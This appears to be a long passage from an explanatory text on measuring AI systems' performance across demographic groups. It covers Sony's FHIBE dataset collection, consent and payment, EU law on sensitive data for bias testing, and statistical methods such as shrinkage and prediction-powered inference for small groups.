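Scraping works best when a public source already contains the right groups, as parliamentary websites did for Gender Shades. Even when a license permits copying a photograph, the person in it may not have consented, because the photographer usually chooses the license and the person may not know about it. Most websites also offer no way to contact or pay the people shown.

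Only deployment records can show whether a system has already treated particular people worse. Barocas and colleagues describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues that used the records of patients whom a system had scored for a program of extra care. The system scored Black and white patients with comparable health differently, so it identified very different shares of the two groups for the program.

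Similar records can exist before a system is built. Chouldechova and colleagues tested models for predicting risk in child welfare cases on records that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, already held. But outsiders often can't get such data, and the evaluator can't choose the conditions under which it was collected. Since the organization already has the records, it may also feel less need to ask the people in them for permission or to pay them.

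A team that can work in two stages can first use deployment records to look for gaps and learn how common each condition is, then collect data directly to test the gaps that matter most.

Collecting data directly gives a team the most control. Volunteers can try a partly finished system in the setting where people will eventually use it, which also shows how operators and users behave. These pilots are expensive, so a team can usually run them in only a few places.

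### How Sony collected FHIBE

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is an unusually well-documented example of direct collection. Sony AI released it in 2025 for testing computer vision systems. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas, taken with 785 camera models.

Sony recruited through commercial suppliers of crowd workers. It vetted ten suppliers, gave six a small trial and chose four, three of which delivered the images. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony vetted the suppliers on the diversity of their workers, their ability to obtain informed consent, quality and price.

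Participants submitted up to ten photographs of themselves, including old ones. Sony wanted photographs from different days. If two were taken less than a week apart, the clothes, place and time of day all had to differ. These rules made each additional image more informative than another shot from the same session.

FHIBE's participants had to be adults and had to answer two out of three multiple-choice questions correctly to show that they understood English. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under U.S. sanctions, and the U.S. states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. In every country, the participants are English speakers who do online work and have access to a digital camera. Speaking English may correlate with higher income, and so with better cameras and brighter rooms.

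Every participant signed a consent form, including any second person in a photograph. Sony used software to paint over bystanders and private details, such as license plates, in about 10% of the images. Xiang and colleagues compared results on four tasks before and after this editing and found no significant difference.

Suppliers couldn't pay participants to recruit others, and they could help participants sign up only by giving technical support. Sony wanted to prevent anyone from being rushed through the consent form.

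Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony has committed to handling requests within 30 days. It replaces the withdrawn images with similar ones where possible and tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. It can't undo research or software that others have already based on the images.

This protects participants but makes results harder to reproduce, because the exact data used in an older evaluation may no longer be available. Evaluators should record which version of the dataset they used.

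Suppliers had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment to people who submitted photographs was 12 times that minimum.

Participants reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and hair. They also described the lighting, weather, scene and camera position, while exposure settings came from the image files. Annotators labeled head pose and camera distance, and marked the positions and outlines of body parts. If a checker disagreed with a participant about a visible feature such as hair type, the dataset includes both answers.

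FHIBE sorts skin tone into six Fitzpatrick categories, but Sony used color palettes to help people choose, so the labels describe the skin's color rather than its reaction to the sun.

To check reliability, each supplier had its workers label the same 70 images three times. For categories such as scene, pose and hairstyle, Sony measured agreement with the Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = labels that both annotators chose ÷ labels that either annotator chose

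Agreement on these categories was above 80% within each supplier but only 70% between suppliers. The 70% figure is below the 75% that Sony generally considered acceptable, according to Hutiri and Hoag's separate account of the annotation work. Agreement on the outlines and positions of body parts was above 90%. An evaluator who uses FHIBE's scene or pose labels to explain a gap should allow for some mistakes in them.

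### What Sony rejected and what it paid

Barely a third of the submitted images reached the final dataset.

| | Images |
|---|---|
| Delivered by suppliers | 28,703 |
| Rejected for quality or for breaking the rules | 6,868 |
| Rejected for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Rejected because the sender might not be the person shown | 3,848 |
| Released | 10,318 |

Sony rejected about 40 more for offensive content, labeling errors and other reasons. Much of the remaining difference of about 1,800 images was probably surplus, since Sony randomly dropped images from groups that had more than it needed.

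Sony paid about $308,500 for the images and about $450,000 more for quality control, legal work and the data platform. That comes to $74 per released image, or $383 per person, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved. A team that budgeted only for Sony's average purchase price of $10.75 per image would run out of money early.

To detect fraud, Sony searched the web for matching photographs and looked for inconsistencies, such as a landmark in the wrong country. It removed suspicious images involving 1,718 people, nearly as many people as the finished dataset contains.

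Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay was part of the reason people submitted pictures of others, since suppliers paid more for participants who were hard to recruit, such as older people. The rejected images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Most of these groups were already scarce in the dataset.

Some suspicious images probably remain. After these removals, Sony searched more thoroughly for the images of 400 people chosen at random from the remaining 2,017. It found online matches for 14 people (3.5%) and removed them. At the same rate, about 57 of the other 1,617 people would have had photographs online. Some of them may have posted their own pictures, and a person with no match could still be an impostor.

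Recruiting people in person would prevent most of this fraud, but it would cost more per country and produce less varied photographs. A cheaper precaution is a short live video call with a random sample of participants, provided the consent form mentions it.

### What FHIBE revealed about existing models

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, such as detecting faces and deciding whether two photographs show the same person. People who were younger, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry were more often in the groups for which the models performed best, while people who were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry were more often in the groups for which they performed worst.

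The pattern varied between models, so a team can't assume that its system has the weaknesses found in someone else's. One face detector, RetinaFace, did best on light-skinned women with Asian ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did best on fairly light-skinned women with African ancestry. FHIBE records pronouns, so "women" here means people who use "she".

The largest gaps were between groups defined by several attributes at once. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons, so the differences are unlikely to be pure chance. The size of the differences is less certain, because they reported the largest significant gap in each case, and such gaps look larger than they are when groups are small.

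FHIBE's detailed labels helped to explain some of the gaps:

- RetinaFace found women's faces more reliably than men's, partly because it had trouble with bald heads.
- Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of gray and white facial hair.
- Three face verification models were less accurate for women, and Xiang and colleagues traced this to women's more varied hairstyles.

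These explanations suggest different remedies. If varied hairstyles cause the errors, a developer can make the model less sensitive to hair without collecting more photographs of women. But the evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to photograph the same people with different hairstyles.

The labels also helped investigate a contradiction between datasets. Models that detect whole people were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE but for people with lighter skin on FACET. For one of these models, accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images where most of the body was visible, accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. Body visibility is therefore a plausible explanation for the contradiction, but this subset has fewer images than the full dataset, so a real gap could have gone undetected.

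The team also tested two older models that connect images with text. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". BLIP-2 sometimes answered a question about a person's job with "thief" or "drug dealer". When asked what crime someone had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people with African or Asian ancestry. An accuracy score wouldn't measure harms like these.

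### How small FHIBE's groups are

Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but didn't achieve this. About 45% of the images come from Africa, 41% from Asia and Oceania, and 4% from Europe. Younger people are overrepresented, and older people are scarce.

Adding skin tone and more precise ancestry produces 1,234 intersectional groups with a median of nine images each. Since most people supplied several images, a typical group has only one or two people. Without ancestry, there are 92 groups with a median of 42 images each, from about eight people.

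Even ten people are too few for a precise estimate of accuracy. If each person supplies six images, the correlation ρ between results from the same person is 0.3, and the system is 90% accurate, the 60 images have an effective sample size of 24. The confidence interval for accuracy is then ±12 points.

On the same assumptions, about 285 people per group are enough to detect a five-point gap. FHIBE's 1,981 people would fill six such groups if Sony had recruited equally from each. The dataset is well suited to comparing a few broad groups, but for most of the 1,234 smaller ones, it can only help identify which groups to study next.

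FHIBE's photographs are also easier than many that a system will process in use. People tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and models often scored higher on FHIBE than on web datasets. FHIBE is less visually varied than MIAP, with a Vendi score (a measure of visual variety) of 70 compared with 151. Error rates measured on FHIBE may therefore underestimate the errors of a system that processes crowded or poorly framed pictures.

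Finally, FHIBE's license rules out some of the uses where errors matter most. Evaluators can't use the dataset to test tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition, or certain high-risk systems used in employment, education and immigration. Nobody may use it for training, except in work on detecting or reducing bias.

### Casual Conversations v2 and a clinical dataset

Meta's Casual Conversations v2 is larger but narrower. It has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Participants reported their own age, gender, language and disability status, and annotators labeled skin tone, recording setup and the sound of each person's voice.

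With the same ρ of 0.3, Casual Conversations v2 has enough people to test about 18 equal groups for a five-point gap, compared with six for FHIBE. But none of its videos come from Africa or Europe, and most show the head and shoulders of someone indoors, facing the camera. Its Vendi score is 42. It is better for comparing many groups in video calls, while FHIBE is better for systems that must recognize whole bodies in varied places. Xiang and colleagues add that the makers of Casual Conversations v2 published few details about how they obtained consent.

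The skin tone study by Weir and colleagues, described earlier, is an example of direct data collection in health care. Its colorimeter readings are much better than the skin tone labels in FHIBE, and nobody could pose as someone else. But its 64 patients all came from one hospital, with only about 11 per skin type. That is enough for a study of measurement methods, but a comparison of a diagnostic system's accuracy across skin types would need far more patients.

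### Obstacles inside companies

Few teams have Sony's resources. Many of the practitioners Madaio and colleagues worked with had trouble getting any data. One said their team "barely" had access to datasets and took whatever it could get. Another team had no approved method for collecting demographic data, and its customer contracts meant it would first have to change its software or its data-sharing terms.

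Expertise was also scarce. Participants didn't know whether to pay for a focus group, commission a dataset or do something else. One team had no budget for extra data collection or labeling.

These shortages affected which groups the teams wanted to test. Some proposed starting with groups they already had data on or were already working with, an approach that tends to favor people who already appear in the data. Others favored problems that were easy to fix, such as poor performance on British English, although British English speakers are unlikely to be the worst served. Commercial priorities also influenced the choice, because companies often launched products first in their most valuable markets.

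The real situation may have been worse than the study suggests, because Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so their participants were probably more interested in the subject than most practitioners. Even so, no team met to continue its evaluation plan in the two to six weeks between workshop sessions, though the researchers had encouraged this. The study dates from 2022 and covered mostly language products, so other teams may face different problems today.

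One participant wanted a central group to supply test data to the whole company. Madaio and colleagues doubt that one collection could suit every product and country. A central group could still help with things that teams can share, such as consent forms, questionnaires, supplier contracts and legal advice.

### Who can take part

A collection tool can exclude the people whose data is most needed for the evaluation. Barocas and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which many people with disabilities couldn't record and upload the video or speech samples that might have improved systems for people like them. A speech dataset collected through such a tool would include only the speakers who could use it, and would probably make a speech recognizer look better than it is.

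Teams should test the recording tool with members of each group before recruitment starts. They can offer alternatives, such as a visit from a researcher or a recording by phone, but should use each one with some people from every group so that the recording method doesn't become another difference between groups. They should also count the people who start but don't finish.

Protecting participants can conflict with including them. Sony banned helping people sign up for its FHIBE dataset, which reduced the risk that they would be pressured to join but may have kept out people who needed help with the website. Sony also excluded adults whose disability or illness could seriously limit their ability to protect themselves. It published disability status only as totals for the whole dataset, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from using FHIBE to measure how well AI systems perform for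 disabled people.

### Whether to ask disadvantaged groups for more data

Direct collection also raises a question of justice. Raji and colleagues, cited by Barocas and colleagues, argue that it burdens disadvantaged groups more, because they have to provide their data before anyone will fix a system that fails them.

Recruiting equal numbers from each group adds to the burden on small groups. In a town of 100,000 people where 1% belong to group B, a study that needs 700 people from each group has to recruit 70% of B's members but only 0.7% of everyone else. If several companies run separate studies, the same members of B will get repeated requests.

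Participants also take risks. Sony warned its participants that others might misuse their published photographs, for instance to make deepfakes. A dataset that records who belongs to a vulnerable group can be dangerous. Some people may also not want the system to improve, because face recognition that makes fewer wrongful matches can also be more effective for surveillance of people it previously recognized poorly.

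The main argument for asking people for their data is that the alternatives are often worse for them. Without it, a company will guess their group membership from photographs or names, or launch the system untested. People who are asked directly can describe themselves, be paid, or refuse, which they can't do when their data is scraped.

On balance, asking a group's members for data is justified when the system is likely to affect them and they have a real chance to influence what happens next, including by concluding that nobody should use the system on them. The case is much weaker if the company has no plan to act on the results, or if an existing dataset could answer the question.

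Paying people too little exploits them, but paying a lot can make it hard for a poor person to refuse to have their face published. This is a concern for the FHIBE dataset, where 71.5% of the images come from lower-middle-income countries and the median payment was 12 times the minimum wage. Letting people withdraw later and keep the money is a good safeguard.

Companies can reduce the burden by using a power calculation to avoid recruiting more people than they need, and by sharing data when participants agree. They can also give members of the group a say in the plan and tell them the results.

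### The law on sensitive attributes in late 2026

In the European Union, collecting group labels can be illegal. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover race or ethnicity, health, sex life, sexual orientation, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone, according to the notes to an online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, a new provision on bias testing.

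Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of data that reveals ethnic origin, but its list of special categories doesn't include age or gender. This makes it easier to test for gaps between men and women than between ethnic groups. Skin tone isn't listed either, but a skin tone label could still fall under Article 9 if it reveals someone's ethnic origin.

Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and it suits direct collection. Another covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for it. The AI Act does so for bias testing. In the original 2024 act, this provision applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and border control.

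The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with the broader Article 4a. Providers of other AI systems and models can now rely on it too, as can deployers, the organizations that use AI systems. For them, the possible bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Whoever relies on Article 4a must process only what is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions:

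- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, including by pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
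- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data wasn't enough.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and organizations can already use Article 4a. The main requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, so providers can test for bias before they have to comply. For other systems, and for deployers, Article 4a permits testing but does not require it.

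Read literally, the condition banning access by other parties prevents a company from giving the labeled data to outside researchers, so a public benchmark needs consent instead. Under the deletion rule, a company may have to collect labels again to test a later version of its system.

Evaluators also have to explain why their data is strictly necessary. They can support this with a power calculation, which shows how many people the test needs. The first condition requires them to consider synthetic data. The next section covers its limits.

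In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities recommended that the use of sensitive data for bias testing remain strictly necessary and narrowly defined, the National Law Review reports. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" standard. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to pass through the EU's legislative process as of 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Teams should check the current wording of Article 9 of the GDPR before they collect any data.

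In the United States, the rules depend much more on the industry and the state. Employers report their workers' race to the government, so they may have the labels to test a hiring tool. Lenders generally can't ask people who apply for car loans or credit cards for their race, so a car lender usually has to estimate it or find volunteers outside its application process.

State law can also affect whose images a dataset includes. Barocas and colleagues note that Illinois's biometric privacy law has led to extensive litigation over how companies collect and use residents' biometric information. Hutiri and Hoag don't explain why Sony excluded Illinois and three other states from FHIBE, but legal risk is a likely reason.

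## Estimating performance for groups that stay small

Some groups stay small no matter how hard a team recruits. The simplest responses are to report a wide interval, merge the group with others, or collect data for longer.

A wide interval accurately reflects the uncertainty in a small sample, but readers may learn very little from it. Suppose a system is right for 90% of people overall and for 24 of the 30 people tested from one group. The Wilson interval for the group runs from 63% to 90%, so the system could work as well for them as for everyone else, or far worse. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) examined a model that a U.S. health system used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. About 55 of the 3,649 patients were American Indian or Alaska Native, and the interval for their false negative rate ran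 from 0% to 100%.

Merging groups narrows the interval, but the estimate no longer describes each group separately. If a system is 70% accurate for 30 people from one group and 92% accurate for 270 from another, the merged group scores 90%, ±3 points, which hides the lower accuracy for the smaller group. In an earlier analysis of the COVID-19 model, Wastvedt and colleagues had put all patients who were neither white nor Black into one category, which they later said had little utility. Even their finer categories combined 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients with the Asian patients. Merging is easier to defend for neighboring age bands than for groups that have only their small size in common.

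Collecting data for longer makes the results less timely. If 25 members of a group use a system each month, reaching the 683 people needed to detect a five-point gap takes more than two years, and the developer will probably have changed the software by then. A team that keeps the original recordings can run each new version on all of them, but this doesn't help if the users or their devices have changed too.

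### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves each group's result toward the figure for all groups together, and moves small groups the most:

weight = τ² ÷ ( τ² + σ²/n )

estimate = weight × group's own result + (1 − weight) × pooled result

Here n is the number of people in the group, and σ² is the variance of one person's result, which is p(1 − p) for a proportion. The spread τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies.

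Take the group of 30 with an observed accuracy of 80%, a pooled accuracy of 90% and a spread of 3 points. Using the pooled accuracy for the variance, σ²/n is 0.09 ÷ 30 = 0.003, and τ² is 0.0009. The group's own result gets a weight of 0.0009 ÷ 0.0039, or 23%:

estimate = 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 90% ≈ 88%

If groups' true accuracies typically differ by only 3 points, a true accuracy of 80% would be very unusual, so most of the shortfall probably comes from an unlucky sample.

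The raw figure for a group of 30 has a standard error of 5.5 points. Shrinkage reduces the typical error to 2.6 points, including the bias it introduces, averaged over groups that fit these assumptions.

Tests on real data also show a gain, though a smaller one. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of four language models on different topics from small samples of questions. It shrank each topic's result toward a regression's prediction instead of a single average. The mean squared error was about 30% lower than for the topics' plain averages, so the typical error was about 16% lower. The intervals were about 20% narrower, though some contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In medicine, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026)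 cites evidence from identical drug trials that shrunken results for patient subgroups can be better predictions than unshrunken ones.

The evaluator must estimate τ from the groups' results, usually with a correction for chance like the one by Lum and colleagues. With few groups or small ones, the corrected variance can be negative. Evaluators then usually set τ to zero, which gives every group the pooled figure. A table of these estimates would show identical performance across groups, even though the data were just too noisy to reveal any differences.

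### How shrinkage can hide a failure

Suppose the system's true accuracy for a group is 70%, and the sample happens to show exactly that. With the same pooled figure and spread as before, the estimate depends heavily on the group's size:

| People in the group | Weight on the group's own result | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 88% |
| 30 | 23% | 85% |
| 100 | 50% | 80% |
| 300 | 75% | 75% |
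| 1,000 | 91% | 72% |

With 30 people, the 95% interval around the shrunken estimate runs from 80% to 91%. It excludes the true accuracy because the calculation assumes that this group resembles the others. Estimates for the smallest groups depend most on that assumption, and those groups also have the least data for testing it.

For a group of 30, the shrunken estimate is more accurate on average than the raw one if the group's true accuracy is between about 81% and 95%, and less accurate otherwise. Shrinkage therefore makes a table of results more accurate as a whole but makes the entry for the worst-served group less accurate.

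The choice of method matters too. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) simulated clinical trials in which a drug worked for everyone except one subgroup. The standard analysis, without shrinkage, identified that subgroup 51% of the time. Ridge regression, which shrinks large and small differences alike, identified it 20% of the time. The "horseshoe" method, which shrinks small differences strongly but leaves large ones mostly unchanged, identified it 65% of the time.

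Evaluators should publish the raw result and the sample count next to every shrunken estimate. The estimate is a reasonable best guess when nothing else sets the group apart, but it is poor evidence that the system is safe for that group.

### Structured regression

Plain shrinkage ignores what groups have in common. Data on other women and other people over 80 may say something about women over 80. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use these overlaps in four steps:

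1. Calculate each group's result in the usual way and estimate its variance, which the method assumes is inversely proportional to the group's size.
2. Describe each group by its race, age and gender, and by other facts that might explain performance, such as its members' average number of hospital visits. Add one more variable for each specific combination of race, age and gender.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the groups' results from these descriptions, with a penalty on large coefficients.
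4. Choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and checks it on the rest.

The regression minimizes:

sum over groups of (predicted − measured result)² ÷ variance + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes

The regression reproduces the raw results when λ is zero and gives every group the same figure when λ is very large. At values in between, it explains as much as it can by race, age and gender separately, and adds an effect for a combination of them only if that improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

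Herlihy and colleagues tested this on U.S. hospital records of diabetes patients, using a model that predicted who would return within 30 days. They treated the results on 73,988 admissions as the truth and tried to recover them from samples of 5,000. Such a sample might have 620 women over 80 but only six Hispanic women over 80. Eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten patients.

The regression's estimates were much closer to the true values than the raw results were, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simpler shrinkage methods were about as accurate, so the regression's main advantages are its intervals and its ability to use other facts about the groups.

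The team also applied it to the speech recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had collected. When they treated all 4,282 snippets as independent, the data supported a combined effect of race and gender beyond the separate effects of each. When they first averaged the results for each of the 105 speakers, that evidence disappeared.

The main risk is that a combination really is special and the sample is too small to show it. Gender Shades provides a sobering example. Face++ made errors on 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, 0.7% of darker-skinned men and 6.0% of lighter-skinned women. If the effects of skin type and gender simply added up, its error rate for darker-skinned women would be:

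6.0% + 0.7% − 0.8% = 5.9%

The measured rate was 34.5%. The data included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough for the regression to detect the difference. If there were only a few, the penalty would pull the estimate toward 5.9%.

### SureMap and data from other organizations

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, present a related method that can also use results from outside the evaluator's own dataset. For groups defined by sex and age, it works as follows:

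1. Calculate each group's raw result and its variance, which again depends only on the group's size.
2. Model each group's true error rate as the sum of a shared part, a part for its sex, a part for its age and a part for the specific combination. Each kind of part has its own spread, like τ in the shrinkage formula.
3. Choose the spreads that minimize Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error of the final figures from the data already in hand. This avoids setting part of a small dataset aside.
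4. Calculate the most probable error rate for each group, given its raw result and those spreads.

If the data suggest that age matters and sex doesn't, the method pulls a small group mainly toward others of the same age.

Khodak and colleagues drew small samples from large datasets and compared the estimates from those samples with the full data. SureMap was clearly more accurate than the alternatives on hospital records and census data, with the largest gains for small groups. On recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, it did about as well as an older shrinkage method.

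The larger gains came from sharing results. Many organizations buy the same AI system and test it on their own users. In the shared version of SureMap, each organization contributes only its group averages and counts, not personal records. The method estimates a typical result for each group across organizations, then moves each organization's figures toward that result.

To test this, the researchers trained an income model on Californian census data and treated 50 other states and territories as separate customers. With a tenth of the data, sharing halved the typical state's error compared with raw results and improved the estimates for 48 of the 50. In the speech data, sharing reduced errors by a factor of 2 to 3.5. That test is less realistic because the researchers created the 20 "customers" by sorting sentences by topic and then reassigning about half of them at random.

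Both tests also left out groups with fewer than 40 people or recordings in the full data, because there was no reliable value to check their estimates against. The evidence is therefore strongest for groups that are small in one sample but larger elsewhere. SureMap assumes roughly normal errors, and it lost its advantage on a measure with frequent extreme values. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased toward showing less disparity, and they say evaluators need to examine the intervals too.

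Outside data can reveal a failure that ordinary shrinkage would hide. In the example with 30 people and an observed accuracy of 80%, pulling the estimate toward the overall average raises it to 88%. If other customers have also found the system to be 80% accurate for this group, pulling the estimate toward their figure instead leaves it at 80%. But their results could be badly misleading if they use the system in quiet offices and this customer uses it in a factory.

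One safeguard is to let the data decide how much to borrow. Wastvedt and colleagues had records of 8,449 further patients without risk scores. They wanted to use these records to predict which group a patient belonged to, one ingredient of their error rate formula. They combined predictions from the outside and internal records:

combined prediction = α × outside prediction + (1 − α) × internal prediction

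They chose the α that best predicted group membership among their own patients, which was 0.004, so the outside records contributed almost nothing. This is how a safeguard should work, but it also shows that a large outside dataset may not help.

### Using cases that nobody has checked

Sometimes a group has plenty of data but few verified answers. A company may have thousands of conversations between its chatbot and older customers, but only enough staff to check 50. Software can predict the outcome of the rest, but the evaluator has to correct for errors in those predictions.

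*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) estimates accuracy from the tested model's own confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a 90% probability, they are right 90% of the time, so averaging its probabilities estimates its accuracy without any checking. But many models are overconfident, and some are more overconfident for one group than for another. The paper therefore uses the checked cases to fit a correction curve for each group, with each curve shrunk toward the others. It then applies the curves to the unchecked cases and averages the corrected probabilities.

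With ten checked cases in total, this method greatly reduced the error in estimated accuracy gaps. For men and women in one census dataset, the average error fell from 19.7 points to 5.1. With 200 checked cases, the error in the estimated gap in true positive rates fell from 16.3 points to 4.3. But the correction curve may have the wrong shape, and more unchecked data won't fix that. The method's uncertainty intervals also became too narrow as the number of checked cases grew.

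Prediction-powered inference corrects the predictions more directly:

estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (true result − prediction) for the checked cases

Suppose an AI judge rates 92% of 1,000 conversations with one group as successful. Staff check a random 50 of them. The judge passed 47 of these (94%), but staff pass only 42 (84%), all of which the judge had also passed. The judge's pass rate is therefore 10 points too high on the checked conversations, so the estimate for the group is 92% − 10% = 82%. Its interval is about ±8.3 points, compared with ±10.2 from the 50 checks alone. Getting an interval that narrow without the judge would take about 25 more staff checks.

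The correction has to come from the same group, because a judge may score conversations with some groups more generously than others. The sample also has to be random. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) tested the effect of non-random sampling, using people's satisfaction ratings of chatbot replies. When replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be sampled as other replies, the estimates stayed biased however large the sample was, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less often than they should. Prediction-powered inference doesn't remove this bias, so a company that checks only conversations with complaints can't use the formula as it stands.

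Using poor predictions can give a worse estimate than ignoring them. Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of question from about 27 answers per type. As a predictor, they used either a small model's past answers (weak) or each question's past difficulty (stronger). The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

| Method | Weak predictor | Stronger predictor |
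|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| The same, with less weight on poor predictions | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Weighted predictions plus shrinkage | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, with related question types grouped | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The third row multiplies the predictions by a factor estimated from the data, which is near zero for useless predictions and near one for good ones. This protects against useless predictions and has almost no downside, so it should be the default. Shrinking estimates toward a single average barely helped by itself. Most of the further gain came from shrinking the estimate for each question type toward the result its predictions suggested.

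Other methods also combine information across groups. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) adjusts the weight on the predictions within each group and then shrinks the results. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses checked cases from related groups to improve a group's predictions, but still corrects them with that group's own checked cases. This correction is valuable because it keeps the group's estimate tied to its own results.

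All these methods can make up for having too few checked answers, but not for having too few people. If only 30 members of a group have ever used the system, more conversations with the same 30 people add little information about how well it works for the group as a whole.

### Generated test data

Some developers make up for the shortage with synthetic records. A generator trained on real records can produce thousands of new ones for any combination of age, sex and ethnicity. By generating more records, developers can make the confidence interval for a group's performance as narrow as they like, but the interval only measures uncertainty about performance on the generator's output. If the generator was trained on 30 people from a group, 10,000 synthetic records for that group still reflect those 30 people and whatever the generator carries over from other groups.

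Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) report the most favorable evidence in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*. They generated intensive care records for 32 groups, based on two U.S. databases with about 151,000 patients in all. In each group, they treated 80% of the real records as the truth and the other 20% as a small test set. They then checked whether that test set or a large generated one came closer to the true AUC of models that predicted death or a long stay.

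The best generator gave more accurate estimates than the small real sets in 72% to 84% of groups, depending on the database and the prediction. Its average error in AUC was between 0.028 and 0.081, compared with 0.044 to 0.142 for the small real sets.

The comparison strongly favors the generator, however, because its training data included the records that served as the truth. A hospital with only 20 patients from a group wouldn't have 80 others to train a generator on. The study shows that generated records can stand in for real ones that someone else holds and can't share, but not that they can replace records that never existed. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that generators tend to smooth out rare patterns, which may be the ones that cause a system to fail.

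Language models that play members of a group raise a similar problem. A developer might ask one to act as a 75-year-old customer and talk to a chatbot. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that a simulated sample can match the overall average and still be wrong for every group. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger and older customers, and 80% of the younger ones and 60% of the older ones are satisfied. A simulation that produces 70% for both groups would match the overall average but miss the 20-point gap between them.

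Matching the overall average is therefore no evidence that a simulation works for a disaggregated evaluation. The paper recommends checking the simulation against real people in each group, with the groups defined in advance to suit the decision at stake. It also recommends using scarce human data to correct the simulated results statistically rather than to train the model further. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes several such corrections, including one that guards against relying too heavily on poor synthetic data. But a correction for a small group requires real data from that group, so its precision is still limited.

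Generated cases are more useful for finding faults than for measuring how common those faults are. A simulated customer who types slowly or misunderstands a menu may expose a problem that developers can confirm with real users. The EU's rule on bias testing allows companies to use sensitive data only if alternatives such as synthetic data won't do. Generated data for a small group is hard to validate, which gives a company relying on this rule a good reason to use real data.

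### When the result stays unresolved

If these methods disagree, or the answer depends on an assumption nobody can check, the evaluator should report the group as unresolved. Herlihy and colleagues did this with false negative rates in the diabetes data. They tested for differences between groups and found none, but the intervals were so wide that they called the result inconclusive instead of reporting equal performance.

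An entry for an unresolved group should give the number of people, the number of cases that count toward the measure, the raw result and its interval. It should also state the smallest gap that could have been detected with that data, which is roughly 18 percentage points for 30 people compared with a very large group at 90% accuracy. Leaving the group out of the table would suggest that nobody had tried to test it, and readers could mistake a dash for "no problem found".

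A case review can still provide useful evidence. People who know the subject examine every error in the group and some of the correct results. Suppose a face recognition system fails on six of 30 people, and five of the six wear a headscarf. The team can then test directly whether headscarves cause errors, with as many volunteers as it needs, including people from other groups. Reviewers can find a plausible explanation for almost any small set of errors, so they should also look at errors from larger groups without knowing which group each case came from.

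Reviewers can sometimes tell how a system will perform for a small group by examining its decision procedure, without any statistics. If a registration form rejects surnames of fewer than three letters, it will fail everyone named Ng or Li, even if the test data includes neither. Reviewers can look for such rules, check whether the training data contained anyone from the group, and change one input at a time to see whether the decision changes. Wastvedt and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Hanna and colleagues, add that a review should cover where an organization uses the model, on whom, and how staff act on its predictions.

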